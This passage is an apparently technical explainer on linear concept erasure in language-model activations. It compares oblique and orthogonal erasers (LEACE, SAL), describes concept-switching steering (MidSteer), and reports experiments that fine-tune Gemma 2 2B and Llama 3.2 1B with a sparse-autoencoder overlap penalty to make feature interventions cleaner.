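We can use that freedom to change the activations as little as possible. Write the map as I − Q, so that Q computes the part to remove. The map deletes s when Qs = s, which means that each row qᵢ of Q must satisfy qᵢ·s = sᵢ. Subject to that condition, we minimise the variance of qᵢ·h, which is qᵢᵀΣqᵢ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The solution for every row is a multiple of Σ⁻¹s, so the best eraser is:

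h_new = h − (b·(h − μ))s, with b = Σ⁻¹s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Here μ is the average activation, and b is the minimum-variance probe from before, with s in place of a representation vector. The eraser reads with b and subtracts along s, which usually points in a different direction. Because each row has its own minimum, the same eraser is optimal under any inner product used to measure the size of the change.

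A small example in the paper has a label z and an unrelated value x, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. The activation is (x, x + z), which equals x(1, 1) + z(0, 1). To remove z, the orthogonal eraser deletes the second coordinate and leaves (x, 0), which changes the activation by a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique eraser leaves (x, x), with a mean squared distance of 1, because it removes only z(0, 1), while the orthogonal eraser also removes part of x's representation vector (1, 1).

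The difference can be large in language models. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech from the input to every layer and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The orthogonal method in the comparison is SAL (spectral attribute removal).

| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | Oblique eraser | Orthogonal eraser (SAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
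| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Both erasers remove all linear information about part of speech. In LLaMA 7B, the orthogonal eraser, SAL, raises the loss by 2.55 bits, and the oblique one raises it by 1.04. An experimenter who had only the orthogonal eraser would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech. Some of this gap may arise because SAL also lacks the term that preserves the average activation.

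Obliqueness mattered less in a test on BERT. The oblique eraser removed gender from representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. RLACE, an earlier method that searches for an orthogonal projector, erased gender almost as completely, with a similarly small change in accuracy. A well-chosen orthogonal projector may be good enough for a single property with two classes.

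At certain layers of some models, the oblique eraser also made activations grow until the computation failed, which never happened with the orthogonal one. *LEACE* fixes this by mixing the oblique eraser with an orthogonal one until the total variance is no larger than before erasure. The mixture still erases the property because both erasers send s to zero.

With an exact covariance matrix, the optimal eraser cannot increase the total variance, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it leaves. The growth therefore probably came from errors in estimating or inverting the covariance, or from activations unlike those used to fit the eraser. An oblique swap that uses Σ⁻¹ would carry the same risk.

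### From erasing a concept to switching it

Adding (b·(h_source − h_base))s to the base would turn the optimal eraser into a swap. This swap needs labelled activations but no training on outputs, so a direction cannot be chosen merely because it moves the output as the hypothesis predicts.

But erasure and swapping have different requirements when features are correlated. Suppose feature 2 is active on 80% of inputs that have feature 1 and on 20% of those that don't. The difference between the class averages is then s = a₁ + 0.6a₂, assuming other features are equally common in both classes. An eraser for feature 1 should remove some of feature 2, because a classifier could otherwise use feature 2 to predict feature 1. A swap along s would raise feature 2 by 0.6 whenever it raised feature 1 by 1, which is an error if the hypothesis concerns only feature 1.

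The eraser's optimality also concerns only the size of the change in the activation. The effect on the output depends as well on how sensitive later layers are to the direction of that change, so a small change may alter the answer when a large one would be harmless. The result does undermine one argument for orthogonal maps, that they disturb the activation least.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from removing a concept to switching it for another. It first shows that a common steering method, which subtracts an activation's component along s, is the optimal eraser when the activations have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and therefore no correlations. Otherwise, the method ignores the correlations that make the best eraser oblique.

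To switch a concept with two classes, they require the covariance between the activation and the label to change sign instead of becoming zero. The map that does this with the smallest mean squared change subtracts twice as much as the eraser:

h_new = h − 2(b·(h − μ))s

This is a reflection after whitening, so it is usually an oblique reflection in the original space. It works best when both classes are equally common. If only 10% of inputs have the concept, their average activation is μ + 0.9s and the average of the others is μ − 0.1s. The map moves the first average to μ − 0.9s, far overshooting the second.

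Gaintseva and colleagues note that this solution assumes that the concept divides the whole dataset in two and that the switch runs in both directions. Their more general method, also called MidSteer, drops both assumptions and can turn one concept into another without the reverse change. In tests on language models and image generators, the switching methods worked more reliably than ordinary steering.

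A concept switch is closer to a swap than erasure is, but it has no source input. It computes the edit from labels and the activation it is changing. A swap has to carry over the value from a particular source, such as a count of 7 instead of 12, and then test whether later layers use that value as the algorithm predicts. None of the optimality results covers how later layers use the value.

### Training a model around less overlap

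Another approach is to reduce the overlap between the features themselves. Miller and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B around an SAE with a penalty on overlap. They also derived an upper bound on how much interference affects a model's output.

The bound concerns m features with representation vectors of length 1. Let ω be the average squared overlap between two different features. On each input, K features are active with variance σ², and the intervention adds δ to one feature. The bound compares the model's output probabilities after the intervention with those of an ideal model that reads every feature exactly. Averaged over the choice of feature, the expected squared distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most:

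½‖U‖²(m − 1)ω(Kσ² + δ²)

Reading each feature with its own representation vector gives an error that depends on how much the vectors overlap. The matrix U, which turns feature values into output scores, multiplies the length of this error by at most ‖U‖, the largest factor by which U can lengthen a vector. Converting the scores into probabilities multiplies the length by at most ½, so the squared error is multiplied by at most ¼‖U‖² overall. Separating the interference that was already present from the part that the intervention adds doubles the ¼ to ½.

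The factor (m − 1)ω is a feature's total squared overlap with all the others, averaged over features. The earlier limit on squared overlaps means this factor is at least (m − d)/d, or about 27 for the SAE in the experiment, which had 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. Miller and colleagues found in a small simulation that their bound on the output error was not tight, so lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a proportional fall in the actual error.

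Their penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between the SAE's decoder vectors, multiplied by a chosen weight. They calculated it for 1,024 randomly chosen features at each training step and tried weights of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, as well as no penalty. They kept the decoder frozen while fine-tuning the model on mathematical problems, and all information at the SAE's layer had to pass through at most 20 active features per token.

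The main test replaced names in 30 word problems, using 12 features that each represented a man's first name and switching on the new one at a fixed strength. Every ordered pair of names gave 3,960 tests. They also ran smaller tests with five animals and five locations. These are the results in percent without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
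| New name appears in the answer | 62.2 | 74.9 |
| New animal appears in the answer | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Problem with swapped animal solved | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| New location appears in the answer | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| Problem with swapped location solved | 91.4 | 91.4 |

The penalty clearly helped with names, without a significant loss of mathematical accuracy. For animals, it mainly improved the mathematics. For locations, the new word appeared slightly less often with the penalty. Miller and colleagues point out that solutions often don't mention the location at all, which makes this measure less informative. There were also only seven location problems, compared with 16 for animals.

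Two further measures compare the model's solutions with and without the name replacement: the share of the original wording that survives in the same order, and the difference between the SAE features active in the two solutions. With the strongest penalty, the surviving share rose from 76.3% to 77.3% and the difference in features fell from 0.222 to 0.214, where 0 means no difference. Both weaker penalties reduced the overlap but made both measures worse than no penalty did. Reducing overlap therefore makes interventions cleaner less consistently than one would expect from the bound alone.

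Less overlap may not be the only reason for the improvement. With the strongest penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many SAE features as without a penalty, which could also reduce interference. Holding the number of active features constant would separate this effect from the effect of the angles.

Results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar. The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two stronger penalties also did better at removing the old name. Accuracy on math problems was somewhat lower with strong penalties, but the difference was not significant.

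The experiments replace names, animals and locations, which shouldn't affect the arithmetic. They therefore test whether a replacement leaves an unrelated calculation intact, but not whether the model uses the replaced feature in that calculation. Replacing a quantity, such as the number of pages in a letter, would test both, because the final answer would have to change by a predictable amount.
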